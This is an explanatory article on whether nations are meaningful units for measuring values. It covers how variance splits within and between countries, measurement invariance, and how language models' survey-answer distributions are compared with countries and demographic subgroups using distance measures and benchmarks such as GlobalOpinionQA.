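Inglehart and Welzel, who made the best-known map of the world's values, are among those who take the opposing view. In *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), they write that differences between countries "dwarf the differences within given societies". Their most vivid example is the share of people who say that God is very important in their lives, which ranges from 3% in the most secular countries to 98% in the most traditional ones. By the same calculation as for affairs, 90% of the variance across the two extreme countries is between them rather than within them.

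Inglehart and Welzel drew an ellipse on their map to show the average standard deviation within a country, and it covers only a tiny part of the map. Most nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations away from the Italians, who are in the middle. Highly educated people also differ by country. Highly educated Americans are closer to less educated Americans than to highly educated Europeans, and highly educated Chinese are far from highly educated Japanese.

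The averages are also stable. Countries' scores on the map's two dimensions correlate at 0.95 and 0.92 from one survey wave to the next. Separate survey programmes also produce similar results. The World Values Survey and European Values Study asked people in 22 countries how often they attend religious services, as did the European Social Survey. The shares answering "never" or "practically never" correlated at 0.97 and differed by 3.5 percentage points on average. In more recent data, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) found correlations of 0.81 and 0.90 between societies' scores for individualistic morality and their scores on two other measures of values. Inglehart and Welzel compare such averages to income per head, which economists use without hesitation even though incomes vary enormously within a country.

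For *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) averaged the answers to 26 value questions within each of 299 regions in 28 countries. They then grouped the regions by how similar their answers were, ignoring which country each belonged to. If national cultures did not exist, regions of different countries should mix. Sub-Saharan Africa is a hard test because colonial powers drew many of its borders with little regard for language or culture. Yet 58 of the 64 African regions were grouped with the other regions of their own country.

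A weakness of this test is that regional borders can cut through cultural groups. If two ethnic groups each live half in the north and half in the south, both regions will have the national average, however much the groups differ. Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, therefore repeated the analysis with ethnolinguistic groups, using the Afrobarometer, a survey of 35 African countries. Of 187 groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 (67%) clustered by nation, compared with 91% in Minkov and Hofstede's analysis. All nine groups in Botswana formed one cluster, while Zambia's four groups each fell into a different one. The survey questions were different and mostly about politics, so the switch from regions to ethnolinguistic groups may not explain the whole drop. But it is hard to conclude from these results that either nations or ethnic groups are the better unit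 in general.

Kaasa and colleagues (2014) found that culture varied more within Spain, Portugal and France than it did between countries, but less within Finland, Sweden and Norway.

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) give the most general defence of nations as units of analysis in *On “Nationology”*. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so the spread of individuals is the wrong thing to look at. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that pulls people towards a centre without placing them all on it. In their view, averaging removes random noise and the accidents of individual lives, leaving the pull. When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the variation in those averages. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained almost nothing beyond that.

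Recent research on simulating survey answers with language models also supports using the country as a unit. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared the answer distributions of pairs of countries with those of pairs of genders, age groups, education levels and income groups, and found that country pairs usually differed more. If we ignore ties, the published effect sizes mean that a random country pair differed more than a random gender pair about 92% of the time, and more than a random pair of education levels about 82% of the time. Country is therefore the most informative of the five groupings, but most of the variance can still be within countries.

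### Why both camps can be right

Suppose that the total variance of some value is 1 and that the intraclass correlation is 0.10, so that 0.10 lies between countries and 0.90 within them. A survey interviews 1,000 people in each country. The reliability of the country averages is the share of their variance that reflects real differences and not the luck of the draw:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.99.

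A second survey would put the countries in almost the same order. The averages are this reliable because even large disagreements mostly cancel out across 1,000 people.

Now take one person from a country one standard deviation above the mean of all countries, and one from a country equally far below. The standard deviation of the countries is √0.10, or 0.316, so the two averages are 0.632 apart. The difference between two random people varies around that gap with a standard deviation of √(0.90 + 0.90), or 1.342. If the values are normally distributed, the person from the higher country scores higher with probability

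Φ(0.632 / 1.342) = Φ(0.47) ≈ 0.68,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin toss would be right half the time. In nearly one pair out of three, the person from the country with the lower average has the higher score, even though the two countries are well apart in the ranking.

The same arithmetic explains why regions cluster by nation. Imagine 100 respondents per region and no real differences between regions of the same country. Sampling then adds only 0.90 / 100, or 0.009, to the variance of the regional averages, and the share of that variance lying between nations is

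0.10 / (0.10 + 0.009) ≈ 0.92.

With real regional differences of 0.02, the share is still about 0.78. So regions could cluster neatly by nation even if 90% of the differences between people lie within nations. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013), in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, make this objection to Minkov and Hofstede, who analysed only regional averages and not how much individuals differ.

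The ellipse on the map can mislead in a similar way. If scores are normally distributed and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, an ellipse that reaches one standard deviation from the centre on each dimension contains only 39% of a country's people. If two countries' averages are one standard deviation apart on a dimension, their distributions overlap by 62%, and at two standard deviations they still overlap by 32%. Magun and colleagues cite earlier work in which European countries' averages on Schwartz's dimensions were much less than two standard deviations apart, and they found all six of their types of European values in each of 33 countries.

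Averaging does remove some noise, since people misread questions, answer in a hurry or are in an unusual mood. As *Differences in work values* explains, such errors inflate the variance within countries but not between them, so the intraclass correlation comes out too low. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* gives an idea of how large these errors might be. It followed 10,860 people over 11 years and calculated an intraclass correlation for people instead of countries. Lasting differences between people accounted for 45% (hedonism) to 59% (conformity) of the variance. The rest was change within a person, which includes both error and real changes of mind.

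If about half of the variance within every country were lasting, the 0.90 in the example would shrink to 0.45, and the country's share would be

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45) ≈ 0.18.

That is nearly twice the earlier figure, but 82% of the lasting differences are still within countries, so carelessness and passing moods cannot explain most of the disagreement.

Schwartz had published national value scores for years, and the 2011 results raised the question of what those scores measured. In 2014 he answered that a society's culture lies outside the individual, in the priorities built into institutions such as schools, laws and markets. He argued that everyone in the country feels pressure from these institutions but responds to it differently, depending on temperament and experience. These differences cancel out when scores are averaged, so the average is indirect evidence of the shared pressure.

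Witte and colleagues (2020) object to treating people like items on a test and averaging their answers to measure a hidden cultural value. A reliability of 0.99 does not resolve this objection, because it shows that another survey would reproduce the average, but not that institutions produced it. To test that, researchers would need to measure the institutions separately, for instance by analysing laws or school curricula. If Schwartz is right, a national score describes the pressures on a country's people rather than what those people value.

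### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

All of these calculations assume that an answer means the same thing in every country, a property called measurement invariance. For example, a question about how often someone attends religious services may measure devotion well where everyone is expected to attend, but poorly where only men are.

A simple model treats an answer as

answer = intercept + slope × value + error.

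The slope is how strongly the answer responds to the value the question is meant to measure, and the intercept is the expected answer from someone who scores zero on that value. Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance. At the configural level, the same questions belong together in every country. At the metric level, the slopes are also equal, so researchers can compare how widely people's values are spread. At the scalar level, the intercepts are equal too, and researchers can safely compare averages only at this level.

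Suppose that a translation makes a statement sound milder in some languages, so that everyone there agrees with it a little more. These shifts add a variance of 0.05 between countries to the 0.10 that is real. The intraclass correlation rises from 0.10 to

0.15 / 1.05 ≈ 0.14,

and a third of the apparent variance between countries is false. More interviews would not help, because everyone in the country heard the same translation. The reliability of the averages would even go up slightly. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that a whole country shares. Such shifts can also hide a real difference if they happen to run against it.

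The measured spread is distorted when the slope relating people's values to their survey answers differs between countries. If the slope in one country is half as steep as elsewhere, the same range of values produces a quarter of the variance in answers, so the country looks much more united than it is.

Response style can also cause a shared error, if people in one country tend to choose high ratings. A common remedy is centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from each of their answers. Someone who rates three goals 6, 5 and 5 then gets the same scores as someone who rates them 4, 3 and 3, because both rate the first goal one point above the others. GESIS, a German institute for social science data, recommends centring when comparing Schwartz's values between people or groups. But Julie Anne Lee warns that such corrections may remove true differences. The person who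 answered 6, 5 and 5 may really care more about all three goals, and centring would hide this.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply these tests. Inglehart and Welzel argue that beliefs linked to modernization, such as the importance of religion, are more comparable across countries than most attitudes. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024) go further in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, describing national dimensions as group-level constructs that combine variables that jointly explain differences between nations. On this view, such dimensions need not pass tests designed for individual traits.

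That is a reasonable defence of using a national index to predict, say, how democratic a country is. It doesn't help to establish how much of the variance lies within countries, because that calculation puts individuals and countries on the same scale. Anyone who claims that national differences are much larger than individual ones therefore needs answers that are comparable between individuals in different countries.

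### Which subjects vary most between countries

The broadest recent estimates come from *What Societies Are Polarized About*, which combined twelve international survey programmes and a set of national election studies. The researchers placed 2.13 million people interviewed since 2013 on five scales, then removed measurement error and differences between survey programmes before splitting the variance. The last column of the table applies the earlier calculation to their results to give the chance that a random person from a country one standard deviation above the mean across countries scores higher than a random person from a country one standard deviation below it.

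| Subject | Variance within countries | Intraclass correlation | Chance of the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic left–right | 91% | 0.09 | 67% |
| Distrust of elites | 78% | 0.22 | 77% |
| Commitment to democracy | 70% | 0.30 | 82% |
| Social liberalism | 62% | 0.38 | 87% |
| Religion in government | 58% | 0.42 | 89% |

Most of the variation in economic views is among people in the same country. Knowing someone's country helps little in predicting whether they want more redistribution. It helps somewhat more in predicting their views on homosexuality and abortion, which are part of the social liberalism scale. Countries differ most on the scale that measures support for religious authority over law and government, as distinct from being religious, but even on that scale most of the variance is within countries.

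This ranking also helps explain the dispute over nations, because each side tends to cite the kind of value that suits its case. Inglehart and Welzel's main examples concern religion, and they built their map largely on religious and moral attitudes, which differ a lot between countries. Hofstede developed his dimensions from questions to employees about work.

The percentages depend on which countries the surveys cover. Only 93 countries had enough data on religion in government, 35 of them in Europe and Central Asia, and a different selection could raise or lower the figure. The researchers checked for measurement invariance by refitting the scales region by region and screening individual questions. Dropping each question in the places where it failed the screen barely changed the ranking of countries by spread. The scales for democracy and economics did worst, mainly in comparisons between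 Africa and other regions, and the researchers treat those comparisons as rankings rather than distances. They recommend that future surveys include anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whom all respondents rate, so that analysts can see how people in each country use the scale.

The results are less reassuring about which subjects divide a given country. For countries covered by two survey programmes, the researchers compared which subjects showed more spread in answers and which showed less. The two programmes' profiles correlated at only 0.17 on average, compared with 0.49 for two waves of the same programme. Much of a country's apparent pattern of disagreement therefore depends on which questions a programme asks there.

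You can't tell a country's spread from its average either. On a single question with few options, an extreme average leaves little room for disagreement. But on these five scales, which each combine many questions, the correlation between a country's average and its spread was never stronger than 0.24, positive or negative.

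## Describing a country by its full distribution of answers

The full distribution of answers keeps the information that a majority verdict or an average discards. A reader who has the share of respondents choosing each option can work out the verdict, the minority share and the measures of division, but can't recover the shares from the verdict alone.

To compare a language model with a country in this way, researchers estimate the share of people in the country who give each answer and how uncertain those estimates are, get a matching set of shares from the model, and calculate the distance between the two sets. The choices made at each step can change the result.

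### The country's shares

The share of an option is the total weight of the people who chose it, divided by the total weight of everyone who answered. If two women with a weight of 1.25 answer "wrong" and "acceptable", and a man with a weight of 0.83 answers "wrong", the share for "wrong" is

(1.25 + 0.83) / (1.25 + 1.25 + 0.83) ≈ 0.62,

and not two thirds. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, weight respondents in this way before comparing them with a model. Some other teams count everyone equally, which leaves any imbalance in the sample uncorrected.

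Every share has a margin of error, and the errors are linked because the shares must add up to 100%. When comparing distributions, it is therefore useful to know how far the whole set would move in another survey. Pew's Nigerian survey had the precision of 546 independent interviews. With a sample of that size, chance alone moves an average of about 3% of answers from one option to another. A model within 3% of the published shares is therefore about as close to them as the true Nigerian shares are likely to be.

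### Three ways to get shares from a model

A language model produces text by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. In the most direct method, the researcher labels the answer options A, B, C, ends the prompt where a letter has to follow, and records the probability of each letter. Other tokens get some probability too, so the researcher rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. If there are two options and A has 0.30 and B has 0.10, they become 75% and 25%. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a project that also did this for several paraphrases of a question and averaged the results. The method works only for models whose developers give access to the probabilities.

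Researchers can instead ask a language model the same question many times and count the answers. They set the temperature above zero so that the model does not always pick the most probable token. This takes a lot of computing. Williams and colleagues asked 21 model configurations 193 questions 500 times each, which produced more than two million answers. Researchers can use less computing by asking for 30 answers in one reply.

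The third method is to ask the model for the shares directly, as a list of percentages. This tests what the model can report about a population. The shares it reports may look nothing like its own answers to the question.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the three methods. They first gave models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked for a simulated flip, so the right answer was in the prompt. The token probabilities were far from the given probability, while sequences of 30 flips and directly stated percentages were much closer.

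Results on the survey questions were similar. When GPT-4 stated the share of people choosing each option, it misplaced 23% of answers on average. The error was 28% when it wrote out a sequence of 30 answers, and 55% when the shares were read from its token probabilities, which is worse than the 36% error from giving every option an equal share. Part of the error in the sequences comes from their length, since even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would misplace 11.5%.

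Stated shares are not always the most accurate. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), token probabilities came closest to the human answers in 10 of 24 settings after a statistical correction. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models did better when stating shares than when sampled, but that models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked for shares.

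### Three distances that can disagree

Imagine a country where people rate divorce on a four-point scale, and two models that try to match their answers.

| | Never justifiable | Rarely | Often | Always justifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Model B | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

Model A incorrectly places 30% of the population at "rarely" instead of "never", and Model B places 20% at "always" instead of "never".

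Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …).

Total variation is the proportion of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.30 for Model A and 0.20 for Model B. The percentages from Meister and colleagues are based on this measure. If a model always gives the majority answer, its total variation from the country equals the share of people who gave any other answer.

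The Jensen–Shannon distance compares both distributions with the midpoint between them. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the averages of the two shares for each option, the divergence of the country from the midpoint is

D(P, M) = p₁ log₂(p₁/m₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/m₂) + …,

and the distance is

JS = √[½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)].

The distance runs from 0 to 1. For Model B, the midpoint between the country's distribution and the model's is 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The country's divergence from this midpoint is 0.061 and the model's is 0.051. The distance is the square root of their average, √0.056, or 0.24. For Model A, the distance is 0.31.

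Jensen–Shannon distance is much more sensitive than total variation to the disappearance of a small group. Suppose a country splits 50%, 45% and 5%. If a model moves 5% of the population from the second group to the first, the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.04. If it instead moves the entire smallest group into the first, the distance is 0.16. Total variation is 0.05 in both cases.

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving shares along the scale, where work is the share moved times the number of steps. The distance is 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 for Model A and 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 for Model B. Researchers usually divide by the longest possible move, here three steps, which gives 0.10 and 0.20.

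| Distance from the country | Model A | Model B | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.20 | B |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.31 | 0.24 | B |
| Wasserstein, divided by 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |

The first two measures ignore the order of the options, so shuffling the columns would not change them. Only the Wasserstein distance reflects that Model A made strict people slightly milder while Model B moved them to the opposite end. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, prefer it for survey scales for this reason. However, it counts all steps as equally large, and like the Esteban–Ray index, it does not suit Pew's moral questions. Someone who wants to know how many people reject divorce outright would also do better with Model B, even though the scale has an order.

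Many studies subtract the scaled Wasserstein distance from 1 and call the result an alignment score. Model A scores 0.90 and Model B 0.80. A third model that gave 25% to every option, and so contained no information about the country, would also score 0.80. A score in the 0.80s therefore means little unless we know what an uninformed guess would score.

### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this approach to dozens of countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with each country's answers. Of these questions, 2,203 came from Pew's global surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They then used token probabilities to test one of Anthropic's own models, and scored its similarity to each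 country as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two answer distributions, averaged over the questions.

The model received the questions in three forms. The default prompt contained only the question and its options. With the cross-national prompt, the model had to say how someone from a named country, such as China or Russia, would answer. The linguistic prompt presented the question in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, translated by the model and checked by native speakers.

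With the default prompt, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers closer to that country's. Changing the language did not have this effect. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

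The model also tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

A model's answers can become more similar to a country's on average and still describe a divided country badly. Pew asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and about 42% of Russians called it acceptable while 31% called it unacceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave "acceptable" 0.5% and "unacceptable" 73.9%. This made a divided population look conservative and almost left out its largest group.

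With the default prompt, the model had put 67.3% on "depends on the situation". The prompt listed that answer as an option, but interviewers in Pew's 2025 survey recorded it only if respondents volunteered it. If the earlier survey worked the same way, part of the gap between the model and the public comes from whether the answer was offered.

Durmus and colleagues wrote that it is "unclear what to do" when a country's people disagree. Their score accounts for the size of a minority, because it compares the share of each answer, but they did not resolve how a model should treat that minority. They said they were measuring whether models over- or under-represent certain views, not prescribing an ideal level of representation.

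### More countries, languages and years

Two years later, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) made a broader comparison, covering eight models, 66 countries and regions, and 144 opinion questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. It asked the models to state the share of people giving each answer and calculated alignment scores from the Wasserstein distance.

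GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. Scores by country for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, ranged from 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile down to 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Its alignment with China was not especially high. Czolgowski and Iyasele found something similar with three small models from the United States, Poland and China. The Chinese model and the Chinese population were the worst match of the nine pairs of model and country.

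Liu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with a more demanding baseline, the average of all countries' answers. This average is the same for every country, yet it was closer than the model to the distribution of opinion in most of them. The model did better only for a few, mainly developed countries.

Liu and colleagues tried eight languages in ten countries and found that asking in the local language raised the alignment score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score over the models rose from 0.81 to 0.84 with no other help. This seems to contradict the 2023 result from Durmus and colleagues, but they had asked whether a model questioned in Russian became more similar to Russians than to anyone else, and a model's score can rise without the model passing that test. Liu and colleagues also used newer models, shares stated by the models instead of token probabilities,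 and the survey's own translations of the questions.

On 75 questions that appear in each of the survey's last three waves, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the most recent wave. One likely reason is that developers train models mostly on recent text and recent human feedback.

DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolia surprisingly well, although little Mongolian text is available for training. In 2025 the researchers suggested that the model had picked up indirect signals from regional media. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found a simpler explanation for another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, for which Mongolia was the second-best match among 66 countries and regions. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and so were the shares the model gave. A model that gives a flat distribution whenever it has little information will match any country whose people are evenly divided.

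The 2026 paper also measured how evenly the answers were spread, using an entropy scale on which a perfectly even spread scores 1. Human answers averaged 0.77. The models' stated shares were too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and their token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of the questions, averaged over three models. A model can therefore score well on its stated shares even if the answer it gives the largest share is not the one it would choose when asked the question itself.

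Liu and colleagues propose blending the two sets of numbers so that the top answer fits the model's behaviour. Across six models and three data sets, the blend raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, while total variation from the human answers rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. The blending happens only in the analyst's calculation, so the model's answers to users stay the same.

### How far the scores can be trusted

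Several studies have tested whether small changes in the procedure alter such scores. The largest effects come from how researchers obtain the answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. The models either gave a number immediately or wrote out their reasoning first. Libovický either took the most probable text or sampled repeatedly.

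This can matter a lot. When one of the models, from the French company Mistral, reasoned first, its mean squared difference from the average American answers was 0.188 if Libovický took the most probable text and 0.022 with sampling. Among the six countries, the difference is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the pair furthest apart. With sampling, then, the model was about as close to Americans as another Western country is, but with the most probable text, its difference from them was almost three times that between Germany and Iran.

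Libovický also found that the mean squared difference needs about 100 samples to give a stable result, while a measure that compares distributions needs several hundred. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten. The two measures of how close each set-up was to the human answers correlated only moderately, at 0.47.

The layout of a question also affects the answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. Most disagreement is within countries, so country averages lie close together, and even a modest effect of layout can be larger than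 the difference between two countries.

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) reports a similar problem with the ten questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map. When GPT-4o answered as a man from Bangladesh, it gave the country's reference answer on eight of the ten questions, but on only four after the researchers reversed the options. Ten questions are very few, and a single reference answer per country ignores disagreement within the country, but a person who understood the questions would be unlikely to change that many answers because the options were reversed.

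Liu and colleagues, however, shuffled the options in their 2025 study and found that the new country scores correlated with the old ones at 0.97 or higher for every model. Durmus and colleagues also found that shuffling left their main conclusions largely intact. These results are compatible with those of Khan and colleagues because a country's score averages over many questions, so errors on single questions partly cancel, and a shift that affects all countries equally does not change the correlation. The order of countries, from most to least similar to a model, is thus fairly robust, but a claim that a model answers a particular question as Germans do is much weaker. The order can still mislead, as with Mongolia, because a flat distribution stays flat when the options are shuffled.

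### Disagreement or noise

These findings support a more basic objection, that the spread in a model's answers may not represent human disagreement at all. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that researchers interpret the same probabilities in two ways. Some take a probability of 0.9 as the chance that the model's answer is correct, so that 90 out of 100 such answers should be right. Others take it as the share of people who would give that answer. If a model splits 50–50 on whether people in a country accept divorce, the probabilities alone cannot show whether those people are evenly divided or the model has no useful information about them.

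A third possibility is that the model is sensitive to wording. Suppose a model puts 90% on "acceptable" under one wording and 10% under another. Its average is 50%, the same as for a model that puts 50% on it under both. If "acceptable" is scored as 1 and anything else as 0, the total variance is 0.25 for both models. For the first model, 0.16 of that is variance between the wordings, so almost two thirds of its apparent disagreement comes from the change in wording. Readers can't see this from the average alone, but they can if the analyst also publishes the results for each wording.

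These explanations make different predictions, which answers the objection. If a model's spread comes from ignorance or noise, it should be only weakly related to how divided people are on each question. A model that gives 95–5 where a population nearly agrees and 55–45 where it is split must contain some information about disagreement. It should also match the country's answers more closely than an equal split or the average of all countries, neither of which uses anything specific to the country.

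Baan and colleagues recommend using a model's distribution only to represent human disagreement and estimating the model's reliability separately, for example by comparing several models or training another system to predict errors. A simple version is to ask a model what share of people hold a view, wording the question in several ways. If it reports each time that 55% of Nigerians reject divorce, the remaining 45% is an estimate of dissent. If it reports 20%, 55% and 90%, the variation suggests that the estimate is unreliable.

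By these tests, the objection applies strongly to token probabilities and less to stated shares. In the study by Meister and colleagues, GPT-4's token probabilities did worse than an equal split across the answers, and did not match a coin's odds even when the prompt gave them. GPT-4's stated shares did clearly better than the equal split, but DeepSeek-R1's did worse than the world average for most countries.

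The source of a model's spread of answers can matter even to someone who only wants the right frequencies. On questions with survey data, an accidental match looks as good as an informed one. But researchers mostly want simulated answers to questions that no survey has covered, and an accidental match is unlikely to extend to those.

### What the shares leave out

Even a perfect distribution of answers does not show how strongly people hold their views. Among Nigerians who call divorce unacceptable, some may consider it a grave wrong and others may hardly think about it. A ten-point scale of how justifiable people find an act helps a little, but it does not measure how much the issue matters to them.

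The shares also omit people's reasons. One person may reject divorce because of scripture and another because of its effect on children, and the two could react differently to a proposed law. When the model tested by Durmus and colleagues answered as a Russian, it justified its choice with traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. The survey recorded only which options people chose, so the researchers could compare the model's answer with the data but not its explanation.

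Separate distributions also don't show whether the same people dissent on every question. If 40% of a country disagree with the majority on divorce and 40% on abortion, they could be the same 40%, or two separate groups that together make up 80% of the population. To check this in models, Libovický treated each sampled conversation as one respondent and calculated how answers to different questions were correlated. Models' patterns of correlation differed from people's by 1.1 to 2.1, while those of different countries' populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral set-up that came close to the average American answers had a difference of 1.62. Scoring each question separately can therefore make a model look more like a population than it is.

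National shares do not show which groups hold which view. A model could match the Nigerian figure on divorce while being wrong about Christians and Muslims in opposite directions.

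## Describing a country by its subgroups

A national figure is a weighted sum of the figures for its subgroups. For Pew's question about divorce in Nigeria, counting Christians (51% "unacceptable") and Muslims (63%) in proportion to their numbers in the sample gives

(660 × 0.51 + 356 × 0.63) / 1,016 ≈ 0.55,

which is the figure that Pew published for the whole country. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the general formula. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the population, then for every answer option

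national share = w₁ × share in group 1 + w₂ × share in group 2 + ….

The formula works only if each person belongs to exactly one group. A Nigerian can be both Muslim and under 30, so an analyst with one figure for Muslims and another for young people cannot add them up. They would need figures for young Muslims, older Muslims, young Christians and so on.

### Errors that cancel

Wu and Bodhwani use an invented example to show what a national figure can hide. Two groups each make up half of a country. In one, 80% of people favour an option, and in the other 20% do, so the national share is

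0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

A language model swaps the two groups' shares, giving 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its national share is still 50%, so its total variation distance from the country is zero, but the distance between its estimate for each group and that group's actual distribution is 0.6.

A model's error for a country is the weighted sum of its errors for the groups, so positive and negative errors can cancel. For example, errors of +0.6 and −0.6 in two equally weighted groups add up to zero. Total variation for a country can therefore never be larger than the weighted average of the total variations for its groups, but it can be much smaller. A model that matches every group will also match the country, but a model can match the country and still be wrong about every group.

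This can happen even if the model doesn't reverse the groups. If it put support at 95% in the first group and 5% in the second, it would exaggerate a real difference, but the national share would still be exactly right.

Real opinion data show similar cases in which opposing trends among subgroups cancel out. *Competing Visions of America at 250*, a 2026 report by PRRI, an American institute that studies religion and politics, includes a question on whether the values of Islam are at odds with American values. Half of Americans agree and 46% disagree. Apart from a dip in 2022, the national result has hardly changed since 2011, but over the same period agreement rose from 63% to 76% among Republicans and fell from 40% to 30% among Democrats.

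On another question, the parties moved closer together. The share of Americans who think the country is in danger of losing its culture and identity rose only from 55% in 2016 to 60%. Among Republicans it fell from 80% to 69%, and among Democrats it rose from 40% to 54%, so the gap between the parties shrank from 40 points to 15. Both national trends changed little, so a reader who saw only those could not tell that the party gap had grown on one question and shrunk on the other.

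A party's average survey answers can change because people join or leave the party. If Democrats who were suspicious of Islam became Republicans, and Republicans who were not became Democrats, the two parties' averages would move apart without anyone changing their mind about Islam. To tell whether people changed their party or their views, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly.

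Breaking a result down by subgroup is not always informative. Gallup's *'Family' Top Value for Americans* reports a survey in which more than 2,000 adults could each name up to three values as most important to them. Family came first in nearly every subgroup, so the national result describes most subgroups well. Faith, by contrast, was among the top values of 26% of all adults, but of 48% of Republicans, 21% of independents and 11% of Democrats. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Poll shows Americans’ confidence in US moral values continuing to decline* reports that when Gallup asked about the state of the country's moral values in May 2026, 56% of Americans rated them as poor. Republicans, Democrats and independents broadly agreed, though they may have had different failings in mind.

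### Which Europeans the models agree with

Research comparing language models with subgroups began with data from the United States. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew's American surveys, and compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. The groups whose opinions the models reflected poorly included people over 65 and widowed people.

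Most later studies compared models with whole countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, combined the two approaches. They selected 47 questions about values and opinions from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek each question 20 times in English, and kept each model's most common answer. They dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or specific institutions, so the comparison leaves out some subjects on which people may disagree strongly.

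For each question, a respondent's alignment score with a model is

1 − |respondent's answer − model's answer| / number of options.

If the respondent picks 2 on a five-point scale and the model picks 5, the score is 1 − 3/5, or 0.40. Averaging over the questions gives one score per respondent and model, and averaging those over respondents gives a group's score. Wightman and colleagues compared groups by country and by 15 social traits, including education, income, occupation, religion and age. The next table shows the mean gaps between groups over the ten models. The last column multiplies each gap by five to convert it to points on a five-point scale.

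| Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Steps on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| Most comfortable on household income | Least comfortable | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

Alignment also rose with education, and was noticeably higher for people with a doctorate than for those with a master's degree. White-collar workers scored higher than people in other occupations, and unemployed people scored lower. The models were therefore closer to the views of richer and better educated Europeans. The gaps are small for any single question, but they run in the same direction for nearly all the models.

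The religious gap may come from a few subjects. On questions about gender equality and homosexuality, most models either decline to answer or support equal rights, so respondents with traditional views get low scores on those questions, whatever they think about trust or climate change.

Averages over several models can hide opposite patterns, just as national averages can. On average, the ten models matched the youngest and oldest respondents less well than those in between. Wightman and colleagues found that this result came from combining models whose match varied with age in different ways, so how well a young person's views are represented depends mainly on the model.

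The gap between Bulgaria and Sweden is larger than the gap within any of the 15 traits. That comparison somewhat favours countries, because the two most extreme of 30 groups will usually be further apart than the two most extreme of four or five. A fairer comparison would include all the groups.

### Whether social make-up explains the country gaps

Sweden might score higher than Bulgaria only because a larger share of its people belong to groups that the models match well, such as graduates and people with comfortable incomes. In the mixture formula, the two countries would have different weights but the same score within each group.

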